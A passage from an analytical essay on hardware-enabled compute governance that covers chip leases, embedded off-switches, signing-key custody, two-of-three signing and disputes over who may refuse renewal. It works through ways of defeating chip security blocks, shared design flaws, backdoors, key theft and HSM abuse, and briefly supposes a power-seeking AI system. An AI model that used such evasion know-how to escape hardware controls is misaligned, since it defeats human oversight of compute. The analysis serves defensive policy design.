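Even an accurate meter misses work done on parts of the chip it doesn't cover. Petrie lists this among the possible attacks on his off-switches, since an owner could rewrite a program to use only circuits that no security block controls.

An H100's specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its general-purpose cores can do about 67 trillion 32-bit operations. If the blocks controlled only the matrix circuits, an unlicensed H100 would keep almost 7 per cent of its speed, so 10,000 stolen chips could do the work of nearly 700 licensed ones.

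Petrie's remedy is to audit the chip's layout and make sure that several blocks control every path for calculating or moving data. Controlling data movement is especially useful, since the general-purpose cores can't do much without data from memory. Once the chips have been made, a reviewer can run every type of instruction without a licence and check that none gives correct results.

The factory might not build what the auditors approved. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips. If a saboteur had altered 1 per cent of them, a sample of 300 would contain at least one altered chip with probability

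1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the saboteur had altered the design itself, every chip in the sample would contain the change. The inspectors would then have to recognise it among billions of transistors, with no unaltered chip for comparison.

### Defeating thousands of blocks

Suppose an attacker can defeat each of a chip's 10,000 security blocks with probability 0.999, and that the blocks are independent. The probability of defeating all of them is

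0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. Petrie's aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and a thief with 10,000 would expect to unlock fewer than one. But the result is very sensitive to the figure for a single block, which nobody has measured. At 0.9999 per block, the attacker would unlock 37 per cent of the chips.

The calculation assumes that one surviving block is enough to make the chip useless. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker would have to get past every block, and in another that disabling a majority would be enough. If the attacker has a 0.999 chance of disabling each block, about 10 blocks survive on a typical chip. If the chip remains useful with up to 20 surviving blocks, the attacker succeeds 99.8 per cent of the time. That much tolerance is plausible, because manufacturers already sell large chips with their faulty sections switched off.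 If disabling a majority is enough, the blocks protect the chip only when the attacker's chance of disabling each one is below one half.

The estimate also assumes a single attempt at each block. If failed attempts don't damage the chip, a second attempt at the surviving blocks raises the probability of defeating all of them to 99 per cent. Petrie therefore proposes putting the security circuits right next to the logic they control, so that a failed attempt to alter one would probably damage the chip. Attempts to cause errors with voltage changes or lasers may not damage the chip, so he suggests countering them with detectors that reset a block's allowance.

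Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because one flaw can defeat every block of the same design. Suppose the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding such a flaw. The probability of success is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000045 ≈ 0.01

which is more than 200 times higher than before. The flaw would also unlock every chip of that type. More blocks of the same design would not help.

Using several designs helps. With four designs and 2,500 blocks of each, an attacker who finds a flaw in one design must still defeat the other 7,500 blocks one by one, and the probability of doing so is about 0.06 per cent. If three designs have flaws, 2,500 blocks remain and the probability is 8 per cent. The designs may still share mistakes if the same engineers produce them with the same software, so a reviewer should ask for designs from separate teams.

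### Which adversaries could exploit each weakness

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, commercial companies mostly look for flaws in software and licence checks, well-funded groups can attack some chips physically, and states can edit circuits in specialised laboratories or corrupt the supply chain. TEE.fail weakens the distinction between companies and well-funded groups, since any company that runs its own servers can afford the $1,000 of equipment the attack needs.

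The survey also argues that laboratory attacks don't scale, because even a state could not afford to edit thousands of chips one at a time. This argument applies to a lease on chips, since a few unlocked chips are of little use, but not to a lease on a model's weights, which an attacker needs to extract only once.

In the table, "demonstrated" means researchers have shown the weakness on real hardware. The last three columns are estimates based on the skill, access and money each attack seems to need.

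| Weakness | Evidence | Company | Well-funded group | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work continuing after expiry | Conjectured for leases, from the way GPUs queue work | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Data left in GPU memory | Demonstrated on AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination GPUs; conjectured on the H100 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Forged CPU attestation | Demonstrated on Intel servers | Possible | Easy | Easy |
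| Secrets read from CPU memory | Demonstrated on Intel and AMD servers | Possible | Easy | Easy |
| GPU report from another computer | Demonstrated with NVIDIA's attestation | Possible | Easy | Easy |
| Unverified switches between GPUs | Conjectured on the B300 | Difficult | Possible | Possible |
| Flawed firmware | Demonstrated on Intel and AMD servers; conjectured for chip licences | Possible | Possible | Easy |
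| Meter that undercounts | Conjectured | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Computing paths without a check | Conjectured | Difficult | Possible | Possible |
| Physical attack on separate blocks | Conjectured | Out of reach | A few chips at most | A few chips at most |
| Flaw shared by all blocks | Conjectured | Difficult | Possible, on every chip | Possible, on every chip |
| Backdoor added in design or manufacture | Conjectured | Out of reach | Difficult | Possible, on every chip |

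## Deciding who issues leases and who may refuse renewal

An issuer can stop every system that depends on its leases by no longer signing them. A thief who steals the signing key can license anyone, including the owner of smuggled chips. If a fire or an attacker destroys every copy of the key, nobody can renew a lease. Protecting against one of these dangers can make another more likely. Extra copies of the key, for example, protect against loss but make theft easier.

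The harm from a theft depends on which key is stolen. If someone steals the key that a broker uses to sign agents' tokens, the services that accept those tokens can switch to a new one. A thief who breaks into a key-release service may get the key to a model's weights, and that key never expires. The damage is also hard to repair when chips check the licences. In Petrie's embedded off-switches, the issuer's public key is part of the permanent wiring, so nobody can make a chip reject licences signed with a stolen key. In his firmware design, the manufacturer can replace the public key with an update, but an owner with forged licences has no reason to install it.

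### Guarding the signing keys

A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and signs messages internally, so the key never leaves the device. Petrie recommends using certified HSMs and strictly controlling access to the places where they are kept.

An HSM stops a thief from copying the key, but an intruder who takes over the computer connected to it can still request signatures. With firmware licences, a short break-in might be enough to get years of licences signed. Each example licence lasts just under six days, so a chip needs about 316 of them to run for five years, and 10,000 stolen chips need about 3.2 million. An HSM that made 1,000 signatures a second could sign them all in 53 minutes. The embedded off-switches limit this attack because each licence must be signed for a nonce that a block has already generated. The intruder would have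 to break in again for the next term, provided the hardware limits how much one licence can allow.

Chip makers hold another key, which signs firmware. Petrie warns that someone who stole it, or persuaded an employee to add a backdoor, could make firmware that passes as genuine. That firmware could let chips run without a valid licence, even if the regulator kept its own key secure.

Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were divided into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock at most 50,000 chips, or 5 per cent. That is still more than the 10,000 chips whose misuse his off-switches are meant to prevent, and keeping each batch below 10,000 would require more than 100 keys. The issuer would also have to store the keys separately, or a thief could steal them all in one burglary.

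Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the issuer's private key in different places in case the key is lost. A manufacturer could also build a second public key into each chip and keep the matching private key offline unless the issuer lost the first. The second key would not help if the first were stolen, because the chips would still accept the stolen key.

### Two signatures out of three

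Petrie's other safeguard is to require signatures from several independent parties. Suppose a regulator, a chip maker and an international body each hold a key, and a chip accepts a licence only if at least two of them have signed it. A thief with one key can't license anything. If the chip maker loses its key, the other two can keep the chips running. The regulator can't cut off a company for criticising the government unless another party also refuses to sign, and the chip maker can't secretly license smuggled chips for a good customer.

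Two parties acting together can still do all these things. A government could force both a regulator and a chip maker in its territory to cooperate, so the three key holders should be in different jurisdictions.

In general, if a licence needs *k* signatures from *n* parties, a thief must steal *k* keys, and *n* − *k* + 1 parties must refuse to stop a holder. The following table assumes that each key has a 1 per cent chance per year of being stolen and a 1 per cent chance of being lost, all independent:

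| Signatures required | Refusals needed to stop a holder | Chance that thieves get enough keys | Chance that too few keys survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 3 per cent | 0.0001 per cent |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.03 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.0001 per cent | 3 per cent |

With a single key, the chance of theft and the chance of loss would each be 1 per cent. A two-of-three rule makes either much less likely to do harm. The benefit shrinks if all three parties use the same HSM model and that model has a flaw.

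It also shrinks if the second party signs whatever the first has signed. Nobody can review each licence when a scheme issues 230,000 a second, as Petrie's off-switches could require. Each party would need its own list of chips and owners entitled to leases, and its machines would check every request against that list.

The best number of signatures to require depends on what the parties are signing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a group of states that jointly set the rules for chips with FlexHEG guarantee processors. In the basic version, every state must sign a change to the rules, so none can have new restrictions forced on it. The rules expire (after three months in one example) so that owners have to install updates. If extending the old rules also took every state's signature, one state could block the extension to force concessions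 from the others. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number, such as a majority, extend them.

One proposal for operating licences is that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. A company would then lose the use of its chips only if all those states refused to sign. This would protect honest owners from a hostile government, but it would also let any of those governments keep smuggled chips running.

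A state could also exploit extensions by agreeing to stricter rules in public and secretly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

States could also have different numbers of votes. To block a change by itself, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes, not *n* − *k* as Aarne and Petrie write. In the two-of-three example, *n* − *k* is 1, but a party with one vote can't block a change that the other two support.

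### Choosing the issuer

| Issuer | Incentive | Competence | What it could do by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Protect its weights and collect its fees | Knows the model and the approved software | Stop its own model on a customer's machines, perhaps to force up the price |
| Chip maker | Sell chips and avoid bad publicity | Knows the hardware and already signs firmware | Stop all work on its chips, including work for its competitors |
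| Cloud operator | Rent out as many chips as possible | Knows its customers and controls the buildings | Cut off its tenants, which it can already do |
| National regulator | Enforce the law, and perhaps the government's other aims | Can inspect and investigate, but may lack technical staff | Stop a company, or data centres in another country |
| Several states jointly | Limit shared dangers and each other's lead | Can combine inspectors and intelligence, but may be slow to agree | Stop a member's chips, if enough of the others agree |

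The developer is the natural issuer for leases on weights, since refusing renewal stops only its own model and usually means losing a fee. For leases on chips, Petrie argues that manufacturers probably shouldn't decide, partly because they might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. Manufacturers could still distribute licences from their existing servers, which would save the regulator much of the technical work. But holders would need another way to collect an approved licence, because otherwise a manufacturer could effectively refuse renewal by not delivering it.

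A cloud operator is a poor choice to issue chip licences because it would often be licensing itself. It also profits from keeping the chips busy.

A national regulator has the legal authority to investigate theft and smuggling but may lack the means. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls the US Bureau of Industry and Security chronically underfunded. Aarne and Petrie expect government licences to help against smuggling and misuse, but warn that the licences would give the government substantial power over individual users, which it could abuse.

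Joint control would reduce any one country's power. In one arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, each bloc of states could disable much of the other blocs' AI computing. The veto would be meant to let a country that was falling behind press the leaders to slow down or share their technology, though they don't expect the blocs to use it regularly. The arrangement could go badly wrong if one bloc found a way around the locks on its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign the other blocs' leases while its own chips kept running.

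Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals to estimate when such agreements would last. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning a race to develop AI is worth *W*. An unrestricted race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and otherwise the side that broke the agreement first wins with probability *q*. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, so breaking the agreement doesn't pay if

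*W*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1

With *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, the agreement holds if *q* is below 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56, so the result depends heavily on how much each side wants to win. Locks on chips can raise *q*, because a side that secretly defeats them has a head start while its rival's chips are still restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that only verifies what chips are doing would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves, provided verification could deal with the dangers.

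### The case for a lapse

Supporters of leases want to be able to disable chips without finding them first. Kellerman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. If those chips had needed leases, and no one had bypassed the locks, the issuer could have disabled them by refusing renewal.

Petrie would also have regulators withhold licences more broadly if a frontier AI system turned out to be very dangerous. In his example, a leading laboratory finds that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of developing bioweapons. Without leases, governments would have to identify every data centre using that method and persuade or force each one to stop.

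A lease could also help settle suspicions between states. If a government reports that some of its chips are missing, other states may suspect it has moved them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the government could rebuild confidence by showing that nobody would license those chips.

Supporters also compare leases with more intrusive ways of preventing misuse. CNAS (2024) warned that, without export controls, keeping advanced AI from malicious actors could require surveillance that harmed American competitiveness and democratic values. It said interest was growing in mechanisms built into data centre hardware as a better trade-off.

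### Objections to a remote veto

Kellerman's main objection is political: he calls American power to track and disable chips "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". He compares it with the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. The jet has no kill switch, but it needs maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that the United States could withhold. A chip lease would create a similar dependence by design. Two-of-three signing would answer part of this objection, but only if the United States gave up the power to decide alone.

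China raised the same concern with NVIDIA directly. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and American experts' claims that NVIDIA's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that the regulator sought to protect Chinese users' data by asking NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting evidence. Neither the lawmakers' calls nor the experts' claims show that the H20 contained a shutdown mechanism. The lawmakers were asking for tracking on future exports, and a technology can be mature without being installed in a particular chip.

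In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA denied that its chips have a built-in way to disable them and opposed adding one. It argued that such a mechanism would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because it would create a single point of failure. NVIDIA's chips are also used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so an attack could do harm far beyond AI laboratories.

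Part of this argument applies less to leases than to a remote off signal. A hacker who stole a lease-signing key could start chips with it, but to stop them he would have to destroy the keys, take over the issuing service or block renewals until the leases ran out. But a chip that doesn't need a lease has none of these weaknesses. NVIDIA's firmware key is already a valuable target, but owners can decline a harmful update, and they couldn't stop a lease from expiring.

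Aarne and Petrie would limit enforcement to specialised AI chips and keep it off personal devices. That would exclude most of the equipment on NVIDIA's list, but a hospital running a diagnostic model in a data centre would still depend on the issuer.

NVIDIA also compared kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Its *key escrow* system preserved the government's access to encrypted communications. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and NVIDIA argues that the government's access undermined users' trust. Unlike key escrow, signing a chip licence doesn't let the issuer read any data. The comparison is stronger on trust, because a foreign buyer has to believe that the lock does only what the manufacturer claims.

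NVIDIA's last comparison is with a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA accepts features such as remote wipe on a phone because they are optional and the user controls them. A supporter of leases could reply that buyers would know about the leases and agree to them in the sales contract, but that agreement means little if every suitable chip comes with a lease. NVIDIA's position on optional software has also shifted. It has since made its monitoring software mandatory for some foreign customers, though that software can't stop a chip.

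### Surveillance, rival suppliers and weak locks

Each renewal lets the issuer ask what a holder is doing. Petrie's simplest application needs only the chips' identification numbers, but a regulator could also ask for the owner, the purpose and the location. Kellerman worries that location records could grow into a government database, or that the authorities could subpoena them from exporters. The scheme can reduce this risk by limiting what the issuer may ask for and how long it may keep the answers.

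Buyers may also turn to other suppliers. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that NVIDIA and AMD got a cool reception when they were allowed to resume selling AI chips in China, and describes the Chinese government as wary of American control over its supply. But switching takes time. Kellerman reports that the European Union committed €43 billion to raising its share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 per cent by 2030, but was on course for only 11.7 per cent. A lease would therefore be most effective while buyers have few alternatives, though they would also have the most reason to resent it then.

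Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves AI work to places with less oversight. His evidence comes from export controls and freely downloadable models, so it doesn't show how buyers would react to leases. He would combine hardware controls with wide access to models, under an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's.

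Lennart Heim, a co-author of RAND's proposal for chip licences, supports using computing power to govern AI but has warned about the limits of this approach. In a 2024 paper that Gomes quotes, Heim, Girish Sastry and colleagues expected people to evade such controls, "especially where their access to AI chips or their privacy is severely affected". In the short term, people could smuggle chips, use chips outside the controls or rent computing power in the cloud. Later, they might use larger numbers of weaker chips instead. A strict lease could therefore give people more reason to avoid leased chips.

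Supporters can reply that a lease still has value if it makes evasion slower and more expensive. That argument is reasonable when the adversary is an ordinary thief or smuggler, but weaker when it is a state, especially if the scheme relies on firmware. The issuer should not promise an emergency stop that the hardware can't deliver.

### Rules to fix in advance

The parties should agree on the grounds for refusal before they issue any leases. For chips, these might be theft, an inspection that finds chips missing, a court order or a specific danger that the signers have jointly confirmed. A chip can't detect why a lease didn't arrive, so a contract or law has to limit refusals to the agreed grounds and set penalties for violations.

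The design can also limit favouritism. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a chip that works only when it is close enough to an authorised landmark server. The server's owner could influence where chips work, but could not single out one company's chips from others in the same place.

The issuer should send a signed notice of every refusal, with the reason and the date the current lease ends, so that the holder doesn't mistake the refusal for a technical fault. The holder then needs time to appeal. If a company renews seven-day leases halfway through, its chips will stop three and a half days after a refusal, long before a 30-day appeal is over. In an ordinary dispute, such as one over an unpaid fee, the issuer should therefore keep renewing until the appeal ends. After a theft or the discovery of an urgent danger, it should be able to refuse at once and hold the hearing afterwards. Renewals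 could then resume after a set period, such as 14 days, unless an independent panel confirms the emergency refusal.

Emergency renewal has to cover deadlocks between signers as well as the short outages that a lease's margin can absorb. One solution is to let a single signer extend existing leases once, for one term, while the others settle their dispute. It would also help if chips could always do a basic set of work without a licence. Aarne and Petrie compare this *baseline ruleset* to a bill of rights and would include any computation on a small enough cluster, but they think it would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

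An issuer may also go bankrupt, or a treaty organisation may dissolve. If a developer fails, an escrow agent could take over renewals for its model until the customers' contracts end. Where chips check the licences, a successor must obtain the issuer's private key, because the chips accept only licences signed with it. If one party to a two-of-three scheme disappears with its key, both remaining parties must sign every licence, so either can block any licence. The parties could avoid this by using a *threshold signature*, in which they hold shares of a single private key. The two remaining parties could then create new shares for a replacement without changing the chips.

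If the issuer collapses without a successor, its chips must either stop working or unlock permanently. Unlocking is fairer to owners who bought them legally, and the issuer could prepare for it by depositing permanent licences with a court. But those licences would be as tempting to a thief as the signing key, and unlocking would let a hostile owner benefit from the issuer's collapse. For chips that could train dangerous models, falling back to a small permanent allowance would be safer, if the manufacturer had built one in.
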